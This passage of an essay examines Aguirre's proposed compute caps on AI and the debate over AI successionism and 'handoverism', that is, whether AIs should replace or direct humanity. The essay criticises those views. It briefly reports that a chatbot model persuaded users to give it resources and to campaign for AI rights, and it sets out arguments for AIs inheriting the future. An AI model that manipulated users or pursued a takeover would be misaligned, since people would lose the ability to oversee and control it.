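Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to write at the speed of human thought. Dividing the operating cap by those figures gives

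10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10,000 and 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000,

so one system could run 10,000 to 100,000 streams of text at once.

Reasoning takes far more computation than quick writing. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and that a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per question. Matching that speed would take roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is the entire cap. The cap therefore allows either many quick writers or about one careful reasoner, though the extremes of his ranges give anywhere from a tenth of one such reasoner to ten.

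That would not last long. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the computation needed fell even ninefold a year, the cap would allow nine of those reasoners after one year and 81 after two. The number may grow more slowly, because costs also fall when chips get cheaper, which doesn't reduce the computation needed.

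The training cap has the same problem. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If that rate applied to leading AI systems, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now would need only

10²⁷ ÷ 2.5³ ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

after three years. To keep that capability out of reach, a regulator would have to cut the cap by about 94%. Aguirre says that in this case a fixed limit "would not be a useful one for very long", and his plan lets an international agency lower it.

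Newer evidence from language models gives a slower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years later. But their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of Aguirre's cap, and the rate may differ for the largest models.

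### The caps in 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Aguirre's 10²⁷ cap. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend somebody should have passed the cap by about the end of that year. Without Aguirre's accounting rules, outsiders can't tell whether any developer has already done so.

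Enough hardware already exists for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One site, which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Aguirre counts 1,000 H100s as about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so at full speed the site could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 17 days. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, but a few months would be more than enough.

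Methods may also be improving faster than Aguirre assumed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If better methods caused much of the acceleration, a fixed compute cap would allow more capable models every month.

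gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the burst of catching up might not continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

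OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use loss itself in shared safety standards, and published the figures as a first step (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A limit on loss would account for more efficient training, which a count of FLOP misses. But it would overlook reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but very different scores on a capability index (127 and 149), largely because of reinforcement learning. Aguirre's caps count the computation used in reinforcement learning but not how well developers use it, so a regulator would probably want both measures.

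The political obstacles are greater than the technical ones. Aguirre's plan requires at least the United States and China to decide against superintelligence and then verify each other's compliance. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Aguirre's liability rules could still start in one country, but a cap in one country would mostly give developers a reason to move.

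### Can tools give people what they want?

Aguirre claims that Tool AI can deliver almost everything people want from AGI. His best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He argues that medical researchers don't need a machine to replace them if they have much better instruments.

Recent mathematical results are a harder test of Aguirre's position. An OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased relative. In one respect this supports Aguirre. People chose the problem and wanted a proof, which they can check without trusting the model that wrote it. Solving such problems doesn't require giving AI control over companies or armies. Better automated proof would also help his plan to verify that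 AI systems stay within their limits.

But unlike AlphaFold, the result came from a general-purpose frontier model. If that model took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, Aguirre's plan would have prohibited it. A system that can work through a very long proof alone may also be capable of a long AI research project. So the result supports his claim that people can get great benefits from AI while staying in charge, but weakens his claim that systems far short of AGI can provide them. It also provides little evidence about medicine, where somebody still has to run the trials.

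### Other ways to draw the line

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by *Compendium* co-author Andrea Miotti and three colleagues, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. As Aguirre describes it, all frontier development would go through a single international body, with flat prohibitions where he proposes graduated rules. He endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal. One central body would be easier to watch than many competing companies, though whoever ran it would hold enormous power.

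In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of machine called "Scientist AI". It would build theories to explain the data it sees and answer questions with honest estimates of uncertainty, but it would have no goals and take no actions. In Aguirre's terms, it lacks autonomy but has the other two properties. Bengio also wants to use it as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. As with Aguirre's oracle, the difficulty is that somebody could ask it for a plan and connect the answer to a machine that acts. Bengio would let a non-agentic system become extremely intelligent, whereas Aguirre's caps apply to every model.

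In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement, which Bengio signed. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. It did not specify limits on computation or a way to enforce the ban, both of which Aguirre's plan tries to provide. Leaving these out made it easy for people with very different politics to sign.

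### The cost of delay

The obvious objection to all these plans is that if AGI would cure diseases sooner than tools can, people will die because of the delay. Aguirre accepts that this is "a real cost". He replies that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, and that nobody gets another chance if it rushes and fails.

"Almost everyone" is too generous, since about 60 million people die each year. The trade-off can be put roughly in numbers. Suppose a delay lasts *d* years, and *f* is the share of deaths that AGI would prevent and tools would not. The delay then costs 60 million × *d* × *f* lives. If it lowers the chance of human extinction by *q*, it saves 8 billion × *q* lives on average. The two are equal when

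*q* = 0.0075 × *d* × *f*.

For a ten-year delay, and an AGI that would immediately prevent half of all deaths, *q* is just under 4%. On these figures, someone should accept the delay if they think it would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not if they put the whole risk at 1%. As tools improve, *f* shrinks and the delay leads to fewer deaths. The calculation ignores people not yet born, as well as the possibility that everyone survives but humans no longer decide anything important.

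## Is it right to insist on a human future?

It is reasonable to insist on a human future for now, mainly because nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious and humanity has never agreed to be replaced. Both reasons could weaken. If people built artificial minds that clearly had good lives, it would be hard to justify denying them any share of the future, though successionists want them to have much more than a share.

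### Equal weight for all minds

Weighing faster cures against the risk of extinction counts only human lives. Successionists think this is a mistake, and the moral theory behind Page's insult to Musk goes roughly like this:

1. Equal interests count equally, whatever species a being belongs to and whatever it is made of.
2. Future AIs will be conscious, so they will have interests, and they will live very well.
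3. The best future is the one with the most well-being in it.
4. A future of AIs could hold far more well-being than a human one, so people should make way for it.

The first step is hard to reject. If it is wrong to ignore an animal's pain just because it is a dog, it is presumably wrong to ignore a machine's pain just because it is made of silicon. Even Nina Panickssery (2025), who opposes succession, concedes in *why i am not a successionist* that she could hardly justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans.

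The second step is a guess. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on his widely read blog, imagines two ways it could turn out. In one, AIs are like cleverer people with strange but recognisable hopes, and they fill the galaxy with art, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past. In the other, a machine with no inner life turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, and he lists what he would want in a successor:

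- **Consciousness.** It may come with any sufficiently capable information processing, or only with a few unusual kinds.
- **Individuality.** Millions of copies of a chatbot might be more like a hive than a nation.
- **Art, philosophy and curiosity.** Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to learn physics, but music may be an accident of the human brain.

The last two conditions could be called parochial, since a being that enjoys its existence is no worse off for lacking music. But successionists need the first condition, because AIs that aren't conscious have no well-being to count.

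Alexander also doubts that merging with machines would keep humans from being replaced. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but after that the humans added nothing.

The third step follows from total utilitarianism, not from equal weight. Total utilitarianism tells people to maximise the sum of well-being, including by creating new beings. Other moral theories hold that an AI nobody builds has lost nothing, because it never existed. Equal weight also protects humans, since killing or sterilising eight billion people would be an enormous wrong if each counts fully. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears that utilitarians at AI companies will persuade governments to grant AIs moral standing and then use it as a pretext for putting human needs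 second. That could happen, but the cause would be utilitarianism, and the outcome wouldn't show that AIs lack moral standing.

Even a total utilitarian has little reason to get rid of humans. Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI civilisation could leave the planet to people and still have practically everything else. A strict maximiser would want Earth too, but they would need to be extraordinarily sure that AIs were conscious and happy before removing eight billion beings who definitely are conscious.

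One of Panickssery's commenters suggested a similar bargain on a larger scale, in which people who want ordinary family life would get everything within a billion light years and the utopians would get the rest. Another commenter pointed out that dividing territory doesn't settle every moral dispute, because filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for factory farms in another.

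### AIs as descendants

Moravec and Sutton argue that AIs are humanity's children and that parents should be glad to see their children inherit. Their argument requires AIs to be kin and to be entitled to replace everyone else's kin.

Adoption makes the first claim fairly plausible, since few people think love for a child depends on DNA. The second is much weaker. A parent with several children doesn't normally leave everything to the cleverest one and let the others die out. People already have human children, and most parents presumably expect those children to have a future.

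Panickssery uses the family comparison to argue against succession. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't kill or sterilise them to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She feels the same about her species. She accepts very gradual change, in which each generation comes from the previous one and has its approval, much as humans came from apes. She contrasts this with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

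If extinction were nearly inevitable, however, she would want people to try to build a worthy successor. She might even accept her descendants evolving at high speed inside a computer, as long as the simulation was faithful and everyone in it had a full life.

Panickssery says that biology hardwired this preference into her. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that having an instinct doesn't justify it. Her position is stronger if she drops the biology and says that people who think carefully about their loyalty to family still endorse it. Even then, loyalty has limits. A parent may buy presents only for their own child, but may not take another child's dinner. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify declining to build a successor, but not mistreating conscious AIs that already existed.

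### A right to stay

Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would fight them. He doesn't think fighting them would be speciesist, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to want to keep English colonists from wiping them out. The aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace people by force.

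Some opponents of succession go further and think people have a right to defend their own part of the universe just because it is theirs, even if somebody proved that another use of it would be better. Critics reply that this argument defeats itself, because AI developers could claim the same right to pursue their own projects, and so could the AIs once they were strong enough to take what they wanted.

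The criticism works if the right means that everyone may do as they like. It fails if the right has ordinary limits, because being allowed to defend your house doesn't allow you to take your neighbour's. But people could still lose control of the future through sales, contracts and job cuts, much as Aguirre expects, and a right that only protects against invasion wouldn't prevent that.

### Evolution and inevitability

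Sutton's argument that people shouldn't resist the inevitable also has a version from physics. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes Guillaume Verdon's effective accelerationists as arguing that the universe favours matter that captures more energy, and that people should help this along. Even Musk now talks this way. In 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

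None of this makes succession good. Even if it is inevitable, resisting it could be worthwhile, just as medicine is worthwhile although everyone dies. Evolution favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is good, and has produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Capturing a great deal of energy does not make a successor good either, since Alexander's unconscious paperclip machine would do that too.

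Inevitability would still affect what people should do. If nobody could prevent succession, it would make sense to work on getting a better successor. But that depends heavily on timing, because something that is bound to happen within a million years needn't happen this decade. The forecast also partly depends on people believing it. Aguirre calls the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". If every developer thinks a rival will build superintelligence anyway, each has a reason to carry on.

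### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, asks why people find successionism attractive, not whether it is true. He starts with the discomforts of working on AI. Developers know the arguments that their work could end in disaster, but they want to be the heroes of their own lives. People feel sad that human skills could become obsolete, and they dread extinction. They don't want to be on the wrong side of history, and centuries of progress have taught them that new technology is usually good.

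Successionism relieves all these discomforts because it lets developers see themselves as heroes and the loss as progress. Kulveit thinks people assemble it from already popular ideas, including contempt for humanity, the campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, Moravec's "mind children" and the march of history. Bengio's account of his colleagues explains why researchers look away from the danger, and Kulveit's tries to explain why a few of them welcome it.

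Kulveit gives no measurements, and a comforting belief can still be true. One commenter objected that he could write nearly the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideology of AI doom.

He thinks successionism is false, but he gives his reasons only in an appendix. The best one is that successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for the kinds likely to happen if nobody intervenes. This is an objection to the argument itself, so it would hold even if the psychology were wrong.

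### Who gets to decide?

Even if an AI met all of Alexander's conditions, somebody would still have to decide whether to hand over the future to it. Aguirre allows that people might eventually build more independent systems that act as "wise and powerful benefactors". But he would first want the science and institutions to make this safe, and he thinks humanity as a whole should make the choice deliberately. So he objects partly to who is deciding, and would presumably still object if a company installed a benevolent ruler without asking anyone, even if it turned out well.

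It is hard to say what would count as humanity choosing succession. If 51% of people voted for it, nearly four billion would be on the losing side. Such a vote might be acceptable for a transfer of power that voters could later reverse, but it can't justify extinction, because a majority can't consent to death on behalf of everyone else. Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to make such a decision for all future generations. A ban on superintelligence would bind future generations too, but they could lift it.

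Persuasion is another problem. Kulveit notes that some versions of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A vote held after years of conversation with much more capable systems might mostly measure how persuasive those systems were.

This dispute grew in 2026 with the spread of "handoverism", the view that humans should survive but let an AI direct their future. Alexander wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how anyone could establish that an AI is fully aligned, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied supporting handover, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks his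 writings suggest otherwise.

Aguirre claimed in March 2025 that "overwhelming majorities" wanted slower AI development and did not want AI that would replace them. Polls from 2026 support the first part, although "overwhelming" is generous. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, each worded differently, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

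But being concerned about AI doesn't imply a view on whether it should replace humanity. People may want AI to slow down because they are worried about their jobs. Faggella could consistently want the same thing, since he wants a *worthy* successor and a rushed one might not be worthy. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more relevant finding, that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, though some of them may object mainly to companies being the ones to build it.

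The closest evidence is polling by Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures Silicon Valley has in mind. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that they did not find these utopias desirable. Teslo is herself a critic of handover, and Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so the polling is not a considered verdict by the human race. It still suggests that nobody has a mandate for succession, which anyone proposing something irreversible ought to have.

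### Opponents who want a posthuman future

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term hides a second group, who oppose being displaced by machines but want radically altered "posthumans", descended from people, to replace ordinary humans. Torres's main targets are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The criticism in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* depends on a distinction between two meanings of extinction. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out, and final extinction means that it does so without leaving posthuman descendants. Someone who counts posthumans as part of humanity can sincerely campaign against human extinction while objecting only to final extinction.

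Torres has good evidence about Yudkowsky, who seems to object to a bad successor more than to succession itself. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the organism wouldn't be better. He also told Faggella he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he insisted that people don't face that choice. His warnings could still be correct. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban.

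The evidence about other people is thinner. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes the investor Peter Thiel hesitating at length before agreeing that the human race should survive, then saying he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. That is transhumanism, and it doesn't require that people who refuse such changes disappear. Torres replies that posthumans would have no reason to keep useless humans who were using up resources. Torres seems too confident, because Earth holds only a small share of the resources posthumans could reach, and posthumans might have inherited some affection for their ancestors.

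Torres's worry is more convincing when it is about whether people could refuse. Yudkowsky has questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once enhanced ones were possible. One of Panickssery's commenters imagined that most people would come to see this as child abuse. A society that enforced such a view could end ordinary humanity without killing anyone. That is a reason to ask opponents of extinction whether they would let people stay as they are and have children like themselves.

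### Three futures compared

Suppose people could choose between three futures. In the first, humans rule with the help of Tool AI, and cures arrive more slowly. In the second, a benevolent AI rules and people live extremely well. In the third, AIs flourish and there are no humans.

| Future | Human welfare | Human agency | Flourishing of all minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rule | Good, with more deaths from disease | Highest | Good |
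| Benevolent AI rule | Highest | Low | Better |
| AIs only | None | None | Possibly far the highest, if the AIs are conscious |

Someone who cares only about human welfare should choose the benevolent AI, and so would disagree with Aguirre. Only people who value agency enough to accept some extra deaths would put human rule first. Aguirre fears that even in a good outcome people would become "spoiled children". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small example of what worries Aguirre. A friend of Zhou's spent a couple of days prompting Claude and got a world record for a Pokémon game he had never run.

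But agency is partly a matter of degree. Most people have little say over world affairs now, and under a benevolent AI they could still choose their friends, work and hobbies. If the AI would give power back when people asked, they would still hold the most important decision, but a refusal would make its benevolence doubtful.

The third future can win only on the flourishing of all minds, and only if the AIs are conscious. To put rough numbers on this, suppose human rule is worth 10 points, benevolent AI rule 15, and a world of AIs 100 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, the AI world has the higher expected value when

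100 × *p* > 15,

which means that *p* must be above 15%. If there were fifteen times as many AIs, 1% would be enough. These numbers are invented, which is the difficulty with this way of choosing. Anyone who imagines enough happy machines can make a tiny chance of consciousness outweigh everyone alive.

How the humans disappeared also matters. If the AIs killed them, the rights Alexander appeals to rule out the third future, however happy the AIs are. But in his optimistic story humans may dwindle, perhaps because they come to prefer robots to each other. That would violate nobody's rights, so an opponent has to rely on something like Panickssery's loyalty to her own kind.

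Erik Hoel offers another reason in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He treats keeping the future recognisably human as a moral axiom, because human ideas of good and bad stop making sense for very alien minds. It is unclear, for example, what murder would mean to a digital being that could copy itself without limit. If he is right, people can't say that such a future would be bad, but successionists also can't say it would be better, as their argument requires.

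A fourth future, in which people keep Earth and run their own affairs while AIs flourish elsewhere, is better than the third for human welfare and agency, and almost as good for the flourishing of all minds. So the case for a world without humans depends on humans and AIs being unable to live side by side. Aguirre and Torres, who both oppose replacement, are among those most convinced that they couldn't.
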